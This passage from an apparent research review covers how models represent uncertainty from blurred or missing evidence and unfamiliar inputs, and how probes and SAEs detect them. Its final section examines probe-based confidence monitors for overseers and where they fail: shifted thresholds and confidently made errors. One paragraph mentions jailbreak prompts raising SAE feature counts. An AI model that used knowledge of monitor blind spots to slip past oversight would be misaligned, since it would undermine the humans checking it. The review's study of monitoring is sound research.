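Image tokens that come before the question can't attend to it, so they can indicate that the photo is blurred but not that it lacks what the question asks about. If one signal covers both problems, the end of the prompt is the natural place to look for it.

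### Blurred, ambiguous and missing

A photo can fail to settle "What is the speed limit here?" in at least three ways. The sign may be too blurred to read. The photo may show two sharp signs with different limits, which makes the question ambiguous. Or the photo may not contain a sign at all. (A sharp photo of a foreign sign that the model never learned to read is another matter, because there the model lacks knowledge.)

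Models decline questions about unclear images and questions about missing information at different rates, and which kind they decline more often varies by model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, asked video models unanswerable questions and told them that they could answer, guess or decline. GPT-6.1 Terra declined 65% of the questions about things that were too small or blurred, 84% of those about things out of view and 85% of those about events before or after the clip. InternVL3.5-8B showed the opposite pattern, declining 56%, 25% and 14% respectively.

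Results on still images and documents conflict too. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) found that models abstain when evidence is absent but try to interpret degraded or contradictory evidence. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), which allowed "unknown" as an answer, Gemma-3-12B never chose it without an image but chose it 78% of the time when the image was very noisy. Qwen3-VL-8B never chose it in either case. As with text, these rates partly reflect how readily each model refuses.

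### Measuring uncertainty from the answers

*VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates sources of uncertainty using VizWiz, a collection of photos and questions from blind people. Each question comes with answers from ten crowd workers and annotations of why those answers might disagree. The researchers sorted the reasons into problems with the image (such as blur or poor lighting), problems with the question (such as vague or subjective wording), and "cross-modal" problems, which arise from the combination of the two. Three experts then picked 150 examples with image problems, 150 with question problems, 122 with cross-modal problems, and 150 clean examples for comparison.

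The table gives AUROCs for telling each group from the clean examples.

| Model | Score | Image | Question | Cross-modal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Semantic entropy | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Probability of the answer | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | BICR, a trained probe | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Semantic entropy | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

Cross-modal problems were the hardest to detect on eight of the nine models tested. All but nine of the cross-modal examples involve an ambiguous reference, like the photo with two signs, so the benchmark provides very little evidence about photos that lack the thing being asked about.

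The BICR probe had similarly high scores on bad photos and bad questions. This result is compatible with either one shared signal or two separate ones, because the benchmark compares each group only with clean examples, never with the other groups.

#### Answer length

Some of these scores may add no information beyond answer length. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, length alone separated the bad photos from the clean ones with an AUROC of 0.78, while semantic entropy reached 0.67. After Wang and colleagues controlled for length, the best score based on sampled answers fell to 0.51, about chance. On Gemma 4 12B, length alone reached 0.87, and the best score after controlling for length was 0.67.

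The likely reason is that refusals and ordinary answers differ in length. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer for 46% of the bad photos and 2% of the clean ones, while Gemma refused for 71% and 3%. InternVL3.5-8B refused for only 8% of the bad photos. For that model, length was useless (0.50), and the best controlled score was 0.85.

So Gemini may still have registered the blur despite this result. A refusal is itself a sign that it did, and controlling for length removes much of that evidence. The result does undermine the claim that the uncertainty score measures something more.

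Wang and colleagues also damaged clean photos and checked whether the scores rose. In 117 of 168 settings, they rose more often than resampling alone would explain. But the size of the rise poorly predicted whether the damage had turned a right answer into a wrong one, with a median AUROC of 0.60 across all their kinds of alteration.

#### When every sample agrees

Sampling can also miss the problem. In an example from *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a model calls a photographed bag a "pouch" in every sample, so semantic entropy is zero. Yet when the photo is slightly altered, the model answers "pouch", "bag" and "pocket" across the different versions.

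Researchers suspected that confident image representations make a model's answers less varied. To test this, they took deliberately misleading images that Qwen2.5-VL had got wrong. They passed the final state of each image token through the model's unembedding, averaged the entropies of the resulting distributions over words, and split the images by this average, called visual entropy. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers vary in meaning, was high only where visual entropy was also high. When they altered the images slightly and pooled the answers, semantic entropy rose for the images with low visual entropy too.

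This fits their hypothesis but doesn't establish the cause. Visual entropy is an odd measure of confidence, because training doesn't usually include predicting words at image-token positions. Altering an image might also make the model's answers vary when its original confidence was justified, and a test on wrong answers alone can't show how often that happens.

Visual semantic entropy is computed by asking a model the same question about altered versions of an image. The answers are grouped by meaning, and the score measures how far apart the groups are, weighted by their size. In the paper that introduced it, the score predicted errors better than earlier methods across five models and five benchmarks.

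Keeping the question fixed matters because rewording it can outweigh the effect of the image. When Ta and colleagues varied both, answers with the same meaning tended to come from the same wording of the question. In Qwen2.5-VL, the most common wording accounted for an average of 54% of the answers in each same-meaning group, while the most common version of the image accounted for 39%. However, the rewordings were also bigger changes, moving the input almost five times as far as the image alterations did, as measured by a separate embedding model. The comparison therefore doesn't show that models are inherently more sensitive to words than to images.

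Speech models have the same weakness. Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, asked Qwen2-Audio questions whose answers weren't in the recording. For 92% of these questions, all ten samples received the same verdict, usually because the model made up the same answer each time. Semantic entropy couldn't predict which questions the model would answer anyway (AUROC 0.51).

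### Where the signals appear

*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing an unclear image with missing knowledge inside a model. The researchers showed four open models photos of celebrities, landmarks, plants, animals and other subjects. A model counted as recognising a subject if it accepted the right name and rejected three wrong ones. If it failed on the original photo, the researchers classed the subject as unknown. If it passed, they added blur, noise and compression step by step until it failed, and classed that as a visual failure.

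They then trained probes to tell the two kinds of failure apart and scored them by PR-AUC, which rewards catching the target cases with few false alarms. Guessing would score 0.31 here. A probe at the last image token averaged 0.97, and probes at the end of the prompt reached 0.62 to 0.68. The best of the standard uncertainty scores computed from the answers reached only 0.34, so a model's apparent uncertainty was almost no help in identifying why it had failed.

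This isn't yet evidence of two uncertainty signals, because every visual failure involved a damaged photo and every unknown subject appeared in an undamaged one. A probe that detected only blur and compression would therefore do very well at telling them apart. A fairer comparison would add equally damaged photos in which the model still recognises the subject. Vo and colleagues describe this part as a controlled stress test.

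The scores could be lower at the end of the prompt because different problems start out as separate signals and partly merge by the time the model answers. Another possible explanation is that the model doesn't carry all the details of the damage forward.

Studies of audio have found signals at both stages. Javadi, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You*, added noise, music and echo to speech and measured how badly each model transcribed it. A small classifier on Qwen2-Audio's audio encoder sorted recordings into four levels of reliability with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms). It scored 0.78 on new speech and new kinds of noise, compared with 0.66 for the model's token probabilities. When asked directly, the model usually predicted that its transcription would be reliable, even when it wasn't.

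Nesterenko and colleagues found a different pattern for missing information. A probe at the last token of the prompt predicted which unanswerable questions the model would answer anyway, with an AUROC of 0.77. Probes at the audio tokens were not useful. The estimate is rough because the model declined only 25 of the 235 questions and the researchers report the best of sixteen probes.

A recording can be noisy regardless of the question, but information is missing only if the question requires it. We should therefore expect the first signs of these two problems to appear at different tokens, even if both later activate the same uncertainty feature.

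### Signals that don't reach the answer

A model's deep layers can separate answerable from unanswerable visual questions even though its output mostly doesn't reflect the difference. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) built a set of 1,852 questions about unedited photos, half of them unanswerable. They took unusual care to remove shortcuts. A probe given only the question or only the photo performed at about chance, while a question-only probe reached 90% on an earlier benchmark.

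Eight open models declined 11.4% of the unanswerable questions when asked to answer directly, but flagged 78.0% of them when asked whether each question was answerable. They also wrongly flagged about 23% of the answerable questions. Su and Cardie saw a similar gap between declining and flagging with ambiguous text questions.

For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, He and Chen used the prompts that asked for a judgment to compute an answerability direction, which is the difference between the two groups' average states at the end of the prompt. At layer 31, it separated the questions with an AUROC of 0.92 under the judgment prompts and 0.90 when the model was about to answer directly, so the model has much the same signal in both situations.

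Training the model to align its internal scores between the two prompts barely changed its behaviour. Training it to write an explicit decision before each answer raised the share of questions it handled correctly from 57% to 86%. This suggests that the main problem is that the model doesn't reliably use the signal when it responds. But the direction covers several kinds of missing visual evidence, and He and Chen didn't compare it with a direction for missing facts.

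A similar gap appears with ambiguous images. *AmbiSteer* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) used questions like "What is the man holding?" about photos with several men. A linear classifier using Qwen3-VL-8B's activations at the end of the prompt detected ambiguity with 77% accuracy on one dataset and 94% on another, but by default the model almost never asked which man the user meant. It asked in 3% of the ambiguous cases with steering alone, 44% with an instruction alone, and 92% with both. The steering vector came from the difference between clarifying and direct responses, so it may represent a way of replying more than a state of doubt.

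#### Steering refusals

The same concern applies to the intervention by Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*. They used visually unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises or vague descriptions. To get a direction, they subtracted a model's average internal state on questions it answered from its average on questions it refused, matching the mix of categories. Adding this direction at the end of the input changed refusal modestly, and the effect carried over between differently worded instructions. It did not cause blanket refusal on answerable examples. They compared the direction with random directions and with directions built from shuffled labels.

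However, both groups of questions were unanswerable, so the direction may reflect only how ready the model was to refuse. Suresh and colleagues changed how often InternVL3-2B refused by giving it different instructions. Telling it to refuse when the image lacked evidence raised refusals by 27 points when the instruction came before the question. Telling it to refuse anything that "should not be answered" raised them by 41 points, although that instruction didn't mention evidence.

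#### Clear images that lose to prior knowledge

A model can also get an image wrong without being unsure. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed ten models pictures such as a blue banana and asked for the colour. Some models often replied "yellow". The distance between each model's internal states for the blue banana and for a normal one was about the same whether the model named the colour shown or the expected one. Linear probes could read the colour from early layers in both cases, with AUROCs above 0.86.

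The researchers then replaced the internal states for the altered picture with those for the normal one. Replacing the states of all tokens at a chosen layer switched 60% to 84% of the answers from the visible colour to the expected one. Replacing only the last token's state switched at most 1%. The image tokens accounted for nearly all the effect in most models.

This is good evidence that the models encode the colour and that the image tokens influence the answer. The researchers also report that the final gap between the scores for "blue" and "yellow" predicted success far better than the strength of the encoding (correlations of 0.85 and 0.20). This is unsurprising because the gap nearly determines which word the model writes.

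These pictures are clear, so the study concerns a conflict between the image and the model's expectations, and a model that answers "yellow" may be fully confident. The practical lesson for uncertainty research is that an experiment that changes only the last token could miss visual information the model is still using at other tokens.

### A test across text and images

To settle the question, researchers would train a direction on text-only questions to separate facts a model knows from facts it doesn't. They would then test whether the same direction, without retraining, separates sharp photos from degraded ones in the same model. They would also do the reverse, training on photos and testing on text. A limited search found no study that had done this in vision or audio.

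Hasanov and colleagues came close to testing this. In addition to their text experiments, they used unanswerable questions about images to search for SAE features in LLaVA. Their main experiments tested image features on other images and text features on other text. Steering with the image features raised the share of question pairs that LLaVA handled correctly by 8.3 points when the answer options didn't fit the question, 4.2 when the question didn't fit the image, and 5.6 when the right option was missing. In the last case, a simple threshold on the answer's probability did much better than steering. These differences suggest that the source of the problem matters, but they don't suggest that each source has its own uncertainty signal.

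Existing studies don't settle whether unclear images and missing facts share a direction at the end of the prompt or have separate signals that lead to similar answers. Directions trained on text can carry over to stated confidence, but those results come only from text.

Testing probes in both directions, from text to photos and from photos to text, matters because a shared signal can transfer well in one direction and poorly in the other. Suppose a missing fact moves the activation 2 units along an uncertainty direction, and a blurred sign moves it the same 2 units plus 6 units along a separate direction for blur. If activations otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, a probe trained on text has an AUROC of 0.92 on both text and photos. A probe trained on photos relies mostly on blur, so its AUROC on text is only 0.67. A researcher who tested only from photos to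 text might conclude that the model has two unrelated signals.

One way to reduce this problem is to ask two questions about the same photo. Blur makes it hard to read the speed limit but not to tell day from night. Researchers could compute

d = [h(blurred, limit) − h(sharp, limit)] − [h(blurred, day) − h(sharp, day)]

where h is the state at the end of the prompt, averaged over many photos. The second bracket contains what blur does when it doesn't affect the answer. Subtracting it should leave mostly the effect of being unable to read the sign, provided that the two effects roughly add up. Mild blur would be best, since heavy damage may also make the photo unlike anything in the training data.

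Steering would show whether the model uses the signal. If steering a model along the text uncertainty direction made it say that it couldn't read a sharp sign, that would suggest later layers process the two kinds of uncertainty alike. A plain "I don't know" would be weaker evidence, since it might only reflect a general tendency not to answer.

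## Does the model represent that an input is unlike its training data?

A heavily blurred photo can be both out-of-distribution (OOD) and unclear. A question about a board game invented this morning separates the two better, because every word of the prompt may be legible and the question may have a definite answer, yet the model has never processed anything like it.

A model can be confident about prompts outside its training distribution, although *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) states the usual assumption that such prompts cause epistemic uncertainty. We might expect this confidence because training text contains nothing like a truly novel input, so training can't directly teach the model to flag one. The model can, however, learn a signal for missing knowledge from the many obscure names and half-explained events in its training text, and lower its confidence accordingly. That signal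 may carry over from rare things to new ones, as the "unknown name" features did with recently released songs, but it's less clear that it would carry over to a new notation for a new game.

### Distance instead of direction

Unfamiliarity might not move activations along any one direction. It might just put them somewhere unusual. The standard way to measure this is the Mahalanobis distance, which Kang and colleagues include among uncertainty measures for language models:

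d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here μ is the average activation over a set of reference inputs, and Σ is their covariance matrix. The formula measures how far h is from the average, giving more weight to directions in which the reference activations vary little.

Suppose activations have only two coordinates. On familiar questions, the first coordinate, h₁, averages −2 when the model is sure and +2 when it is unsure. The second averages 0 in both cases, and each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 around its average. If the model is sure on half the questions and unsure on the other half, the best linear probe is p(unsure) = σ(4h₁), which ignores the second coordinate.

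Now the board game puts the activation at (−2, 10). The probe gives a 0.03% chance that the model is unsure, the same as for a typical well-known fact at (−2, 0). The Mahalanobis distance is about 10 for the game and 0.9 for the fact.

Training a new probe on unfamiliar inputs may not help. If another strange input is at (−2, −10), the two strange inputs have the same average as the well-known facts, and no linear probe can reliably separate the two groups. The distance is large for both inputs because it squares each input's difference from that average.

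However, the researcher calculates this distance from a stored average and covariance, and the model may not calculate anything like it. A large distance also doesn't show that any later layer responds to the unfamiliarity. So a researcher can detect that an input is unfamiliar even if the model doesn't represent that it is.

### Extra features and poor reconstructions

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for signs that an input is unfamiliar to the model. They reasoned that an unusual activation should need more SAE features, leave a larger reconstruction error, or both.

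It is hard to know what is new to a large language model, so the researchers first trained a small one from scratch, a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Its only training data was TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. The stories contain essentially no typos, so typos were a new kind of input for the model. It read text one character at a time, so a misspelling couldn't change how the text split into tokens. The researchers then trained an SAE for each layer on the same stories.

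They then added typos, one per affected word, by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing them with letters from nearby keys or changing capitals. The number of different SAE features active over a story rose almost in proportion to the share of words with typos. At layer 6, it was nearly 30% higher when every word had a typo than for clean text.

To combine the two signs, they defined an "energy score":

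F(h) = ‖h − ĥ‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

The first term is the SAE's squared error divided by s, its median error on the training set. In the second term, zᵢ is the activation of feature i and pᵢ is how often that feature was active in training. A feature active 1% of the time adds about 4.6 per unit of activation, while one active half the time adds nothing.

Clean stories averaged a score of 527.9, and the same stories with half their words misspelled averaged 568.7. Modern poetry scored 558.0 and Shakespeare 600.4. The literary texts are useful because Shakespeare, unlike a misspelled story, is unfamiliar without being degraded. Retraining the SAE from three other starting points gave nearly identical results, so the score seems much more stable than individual SAE features.

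The table gives the AUROC for separating clean stories from misspelled ones.

| Score | 20% of words misspelled | 80% of words misspelled |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The energy score does best, but the Mahalanobis distance does almost as well and doesn't need an SAE. Entropy detects mild corruption poorly. The paper doesn't define entropy, but it is presumably that of the model's next-character predictions.

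#### Larger models

The effect was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. TinyStories text scored 771.8 when clean and 858.9 with 80% of its words misspelled, but the two sets of scores overlapped more than in the small model. Suresh and colleagues suggest that this is because Llama's training data probably included many typos.

Misspelling 5% of the words in questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, also lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano. The number of active SAE features in Llama rose.

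The extra active features may not measure how unfamiliar the input is. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell 7 points when 5% of the words were misspelled and only another 6 points between 5% and 75%, which isn't what one would expect if accuracy fell steadily with distance from the training data. Perhaps the models had memorised some of the questions, and a few typos were enough to prevent recall. On a version of MMLU built to avoid memorised questions, Llama lost only 7 points with 75% of the words misspelled, and the number of active features rose by about 10%. Llama also reads words in larger pieces, so a misspelled word often takes more tokens than a correct one. More tokens would activate more features even if none of the tokens were unusual.

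Suresh and colleagues also report more active features for prompts that get Llama to break its safety rules. They fine-tuned the model to make its features on these prompts resemble those on unsuccessful ones, which made it refuse far more often. They used the same method on error-filled speech transcripts, making the features resemble those for the clean text. Accuracy on questions about the transcripts rose from 49% to 58%, but accuracy on the clean text also rose, from 60% to 68%. The training seems to have helped with the task in general, so these results provide little evidence that unfamiliarity was causing the errors.

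#### Unfamiliar to the model, or to the SAE?

Like a probe, an SAE has its own training data, so an input can be unlike that data but ordinary for the model. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that, in a widely used set of SAEs for GPT-2, the reconstruction error for a single token was lower the more common that token was in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. The paper attributes this to the SAEs' training, which gives common tokens far more weight.

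In the TinyStories experiment, the model and the SAE learned from the same text, so the problem hardly arises. But the company Goodfire trained the Llama SAE on chat logs, so a fairy tale might get a high score from it even though Llama has processed a great many fairy tales. Comparing clean and misspelled versions of the same story removes some of this effect, but misspellings could also be rarer in the SAE's data than in Llama's. One could check by training a second SAE on different text and seeing whether the same inputs still get high scores.

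### Novel images

Researchers have a much better idea of what is new to the model when it is an image classifier. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) studied two classifiers trained on ImageNet photos, the transformer ViT-B/16 and the older convolutional network ResNet-50. They trained SAEs on several layers of each, also with ImageNet. For each new image, they compared its SAE features with the average features for the network's predicted class. The score is the cosine similarity between the two, averaged over layers, so it doesn't use the SAE's reconstruction error.

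On images of new kinds of objects, the method had an average AUROC of 0.924 for ViT, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven existing methods. For ResNet-50, the lead was tiny (0.896 against 0.893). The method is detecting inputs that are new to the model itself, since chest scans and handwritten digits are unlike ImageNet photos.

An unfamiliar input can look normal when judged only by the model's output. For ViT, a score based on the output logits separated digits from ImageNet photos with an AUROC of 0.53, about chance, while the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.94 and the SAE method 0.99. The same output score reached 0.97 for ResNet-50, so this failure depends on the network.

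The best layer for detection also varied with the kind of input. ViT's early layers separated corrupted photos from clean ones most clearly, and by the last layer the two largely overlapped. Other sets, such as drawings and similar renditions of ImageNet objects, stood out most at the last layer. A researcher who looked at only one layer would miss some kinds of unfamiliar input.

In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) found that images very unlike the training data mostly fail to activate the features typical of the predicted class, while images only slightly unlike it activate those features much as ordinary images do. Scores that work well on the very unfamiliar images therefore tend to be weak on the slightly unfamiliar ones. To address this, Shin and Kim measured a Mahalanobis distance within a 16-dimensional subspace built from each class's most active SAE features. Adding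 this distance to 18 existing detectors improved detection of the slightly unfamiliar images in all seven networks they tried.

Very unfamiliar images activate fewer of the expected features, while typos activate more features in total. These findings are compatible, since the extra features could be ones that are normally rare. (Both image studies used SAEs with a fixed limit on active features, so a simple count is uninformative.) But these results are evidence against a single direction for unfamiliarity, at least in image classifiers. Language models may differ because they don't sort inputs into a fixed list of classes.

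### Unfamiliar, or just off topic?

Many studies of language models use "OOD" (out-of-distribution) for inputs outside a chosen domain. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026, *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*) wanted to detect requests that a specialised assistant shouldn't handle. They ran 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models on examples from one domain and kept the ten strongest SAE features at each layer, excluding very common ones. They then counted how often each feature at one layer occurred with each feature at the next. A new text gets a high OOD score if its pairs of features were rare in the examples.

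The 2B model's score separated newsgroup posts, used as the domain, from film-review sentences with an AUROC of 0.98. When the domain was a single news topic and the other topics were outside it, the AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.98. Some of the mistakes were understandable, such as one on a technology story about Intel's profits, which looked like business news. On CLINC150, a set of user requests with 150 narrow purposes, the AUROC was only 0.74 for the 2B model and 0.84 for the 9B model.

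Gemma was surely trained on many film reviews, so this method detects whether an input is outside the chosen domain, not whether it is unlike the model's training data. It could work perfectly even if the model had no signal for unfamiliar inputs. Length may also partly explain the result for film reviews, since newsgroup posts are usually much longer than single sentences.

*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) shows that text length can account for most of a score's apparent success at detecting OOD inputs, where "OOD" again means unlike a reference set. In Qwen3-0.6B, one score separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but this fell to 0.530 when the messages were matched for length.

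Saghir also found that distance can rank inputs backwards. With ordinary tweets as the reference, hateful tweets of similar length had an AUROC of 0.444, so they tended to be closer to the reference average than ordinary tweets were. A classifier trained on labeled examples reached 0.644 with the same nine measurements, which summarise how activations change across layers, so the measurements contained information that distance failed to capture.

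This can happen because a group's average squared distance is the squared distance to its centre plus its spread around that centre. Suppose ordinary inputs vary with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 100 dimensions, so their average squared distance is 100. If an unusual group's centre is 5 units away but its standard deviation is only 0.8 in each dimension, its average squared distance is 25 + 64 = 89. By this measure, it looks more typical than the ordinary inputs. When Saghir expanded the hateful tweets around their own centre until the spreads matched, the AUROC rose to 0.545. On spam, where distance had worked, matching the spreads made detection worse.

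### Does unfamiliarity go with uncertainty?

If unfamiliarity is a form of epistemic uncertainty, the two should rise and fall together. Suresh and colleagues come closest to testing this. Across clean and misspelled stories, the correlation between the energy score and entropy was 0.09 when 20% of the words in the misspelled versions had typos, and 0.43 when 80% did.

Typos raise both scores, which alone creates a correlation between them and may explain the second figure. If each score followed a normal distribution and half the stories were clean, then even if the scores were otherwise unrelated, the AUROCs in the table would imply correlations of about 0.07 and 0.44, which are almost exactly the reported values. So among stories with the same level of corruption, the energy score is probably only weakly related to entropy.

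But entropy also reflects the many ways a story could continue. A fine-tuning experiment gives a better clue to epistemic uncertainty, the part that more training could reduce. Suresh and colleagues sorted misspelled stories by each score, divided them into tenths and trained the small model on one tenth at a time. Training on the highest-scoring tenth instead of the lowest reduced the final loss on other misspelled stories by 2.9% for the energy score, 1.6% for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.1% for entropy. The model therefore learned slightly more from the unfamiliar stories. The gains were minimal in Llama.

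Distance has done less well at detecting hallucinations. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compared 46 uncertainty scores on four datasets and three older models (Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2). The Mahalanobis distance was among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. They suggest that a made-up answer needn't look unusual inside the model, because the model produced it. They also measured distance from a set of 1,000 examples from each benchmark, which can't show what was new to the model.

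These findings fit the earlier image-classifier benchmark, in which Mahalanobis distance was only weakly related to a score based on the classifier's outputs. Unfamiliarity looks at least partly separate from uncertainty in a model's outputs. None of these studies compared unfamiliarity with a direction for missing facts, so the two could still be related inside the model.

A limited search also found no experiment that tests all four kinds of uncertainty in one model. This may be partly because most studies, as Liang and colleagues note, evaluate uncertainty scores by how well they predict correctness, which doesn't require separating the causes of uncertainty.

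Such an experiment would need unfamiliar inputs that the model can handle confidently. The board game could provide these if the prompt included the rules and asked about a move they plainly forbid. The postmaster question is an ordinary sentence about something the model doesn't know. A score that is high for the game and low for the postmaster question measures novelty, while one with the opposite pattern measures missing knowledge. Researchers could add open-ended requests and blurred photos, each with a matched version that leaves no doubt, and run everything through one vision-language model with public training data. They could then train a probe on each of the four kinds of input and test it on the other three. For the unfamiliar inputs, they should also record their distance from the training data, since there may be no direction for a probe to find.

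## Could overseers monitor confidence with a single signal?

A single uncertainty direction that worked in every subject would make a model much easier to oversee. An overseer could find the direction once, using trivia questions with known answers, then monitor it while the model answered questions about medicine, code or law, without collecting labeled examples in each subject. The monitoring would also add very little computation. For Llama-3.1-8B, one score takes about 4,000 multiplications per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for the model itself.

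Companies already run probes on live models, but for purposes other than measuring confidence. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that some probes monitor production models for misuse. It also finds that small numerical differences between the training and serving setups changed a probe's accuracy on prompts by at most 0.47 points. *Undercurrent* (2026) presents software that applies probes to many live requests at once and can stop a reply midway. The software doesn't include trained probes, so an overseer would have to supply one for confidence.

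But even with a shared direction, a confidence monitor needs a threshold that works in every subject, and it has to catch errors that the model makes confidently. A warning should also indicate what to do next, such as looking up a fact, asking the user what they meant, requesting a better image or handing the question to a person.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose an overseer calibrates an uncertainty monitor on trivia questions. The scores of correct answers follow a normal distribution, and a cutoff 1.645 standard deviations above their average flags 5% of them. On legal questions, all scores are one standard deviation higher, perhaps because legal writing contains so many qualifications. The same cutoff is now only 0.645 standard deviations above the average for correct answers, so the monitor wrongly flags 26% of them.

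A downward shift in scores is harder to notice. Suppose wrong answers score two standard deviations higher than correct ones in every subject. The cutoff then catches 64% of the wrong trivia answers, but only 26% of the wrong answers in a subject where all scores are one standard deviation lower. False alarms nearly disappear in that subject, so the monitor might appear to be working unusually well.

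The AUROC is 0.92 in all three subjects, because it depends only on how answers rank within a subject. A probe can therefore have a high AUROC in a new subject and still need a new threshold there.

*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) found a shift of about this size with probes that detect unsafe requests. A threshold that should have flagged 5% of safe prompts flagged 27% to 31% of those in another collection, XSTest. Recalibrating on half of XSTest's 250 safe prompts brought the rate on the other half back to about 5%. However, the share of unsafe prompts caught at that rate ranged from 6% to 86%, depending on the probe. The equivalent fix for a confidence monitor would require a sample of answers known to be correct in each subject, which would make using a single signal less attractive.

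Thresholds for reasoning and factual questions have similar problems. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) tests a method for approving the opening steps of a model's reasoning, with a target error rate of 5%. When the researchers trained and calibrated it on arithmetic and tested it on GSM8K word problems, the error rate was 14.8%. When they swapped the two datasets, it was 5.1%. A threshold can also be too strict. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a threshold from Natural Questions approved no TriviaQA answers with any calibration strategy the researchers tried.

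Even with a stable threshold, a warning can be much more reliable in one subject than in another because error rates differ. *HalluScan* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 93% on its scientific questions and 2.5% on its common-sense ones, and finds that such differences largely determined whether thresholds transferred. Suppose a monitor catches 64% of wrong answers and flags 5% of correct ones in both subjects. About 99% of its warnings would be justified on the scientific questions, compared with 25% on the common-sense ones.

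### Errors the model makes confidently

A monitor for uncertainty can catch an error only if the model is uncertain about it. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) studied errors that models make confidently on questions they can answer correctly. The researchers tested Llama, Mistral and Gemma models on trivia and search questions. They counted a model as knowing an answer if it gave that answer in all six attempts, then asked the same question in a different prompt.

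Even harmless changes to the prompt caused errors. Llama-3.1-8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when instructed to be truthful and accurate. Across models and prompt types, these changes caused errors on 4% to 14% of the questions whose answers a model knew.

The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the top two tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold for certainty where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. When the prompts resembled ordinary use, the models were certain in 9% to 43% of the errors they made despite knowing the answer. These certain errors made up roughly 0.3% to 5% of the questions the models knew. That share is small, but a monitor based on output uncertainty would miss all of these errors at the same threshold.

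"Certain" here only means above the threshold, which needn't be close to 100%. But instruction tuning made the problem worse in Mistral. About a fifth of the base model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the tuned model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.9.

Simhi and colleagues also tested ways to prevent these errors. Methods that abstain when certainty is low did well on hallucinations overall but much worse on confident ones. Special prompts did worst, and a linear probe on the model's activations did better. Training the probe on a larger share of confident errors improved it slightly.

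The probe may do better because the model represents uncertainty that doesn't show in its output, in which case a better uncertainty signal would help. Or the probe might detect some other trace of error, in which case the overseer needs a correctness probe, and those often transfer poorly between subjects.

### Where to read the signal

Liang and colleagues compare four points at which an overseer could look for uncertainty: the updates that individual components write to the residual stream, the resulting hidden state, the token probabilities, and the meanings of the answers. In principle, the component updates contain the most information, because each later point is computed from the one before it, and each step loses some information. Adding up the updates discards information about which component wrote what. Converting the hidden state to probabilities discards its length as a vector,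 and grouping answers by meaning discards their wording.

The correctness experiment described earlier added information from these points one at a time, starting with the meanings. The table gives more of its AUROCs on two sets of factual questions.

| Information available | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of sampled answers | 0.922 | 0.893 | 0.882 |
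| + token probabilities | 0.929 | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| + hidden state | 0.965 | 0.907 | 0.899 |
| + component updates | 0.960 | 0.913 | 0.900 |

Most of the gains are again small. The largest gain came from adding the hidden state in Qwen. Liang and colleagues found that hidden states helped most with confident errors. Adding component updates slightly lowered Qwen's score, so a classifier can't always use the extra information.

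The table doesn't show how well a monitor that uses little compute would work, because every row includes the meanings of twenty sampled answers. A probe that reads only the hidden state doesn't need those samples, but it might do worse. Liang and colleagues recommend reading at the latest point that still contains the information the overseer needs. For instance, an overseer who wants to know whether a model's answers would disagree in meaning needs only the answers.

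If the overseer can wait for the answer, the answer's token probabilities may be good enough. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that output confidence detected hallucinations better than activation probes in every model tested with more than 410 million parameters. But the probes could give a warning before the model wrote anything, so a system could search for the answer first instead of correcting a mistake afterwards. Steering along the probe's direction corrected none of the hallucinations. The general truth directions described earlier also detect errors without steering well, but such directions can still be useful for monitoring.

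### Flagging invented details as the model writes

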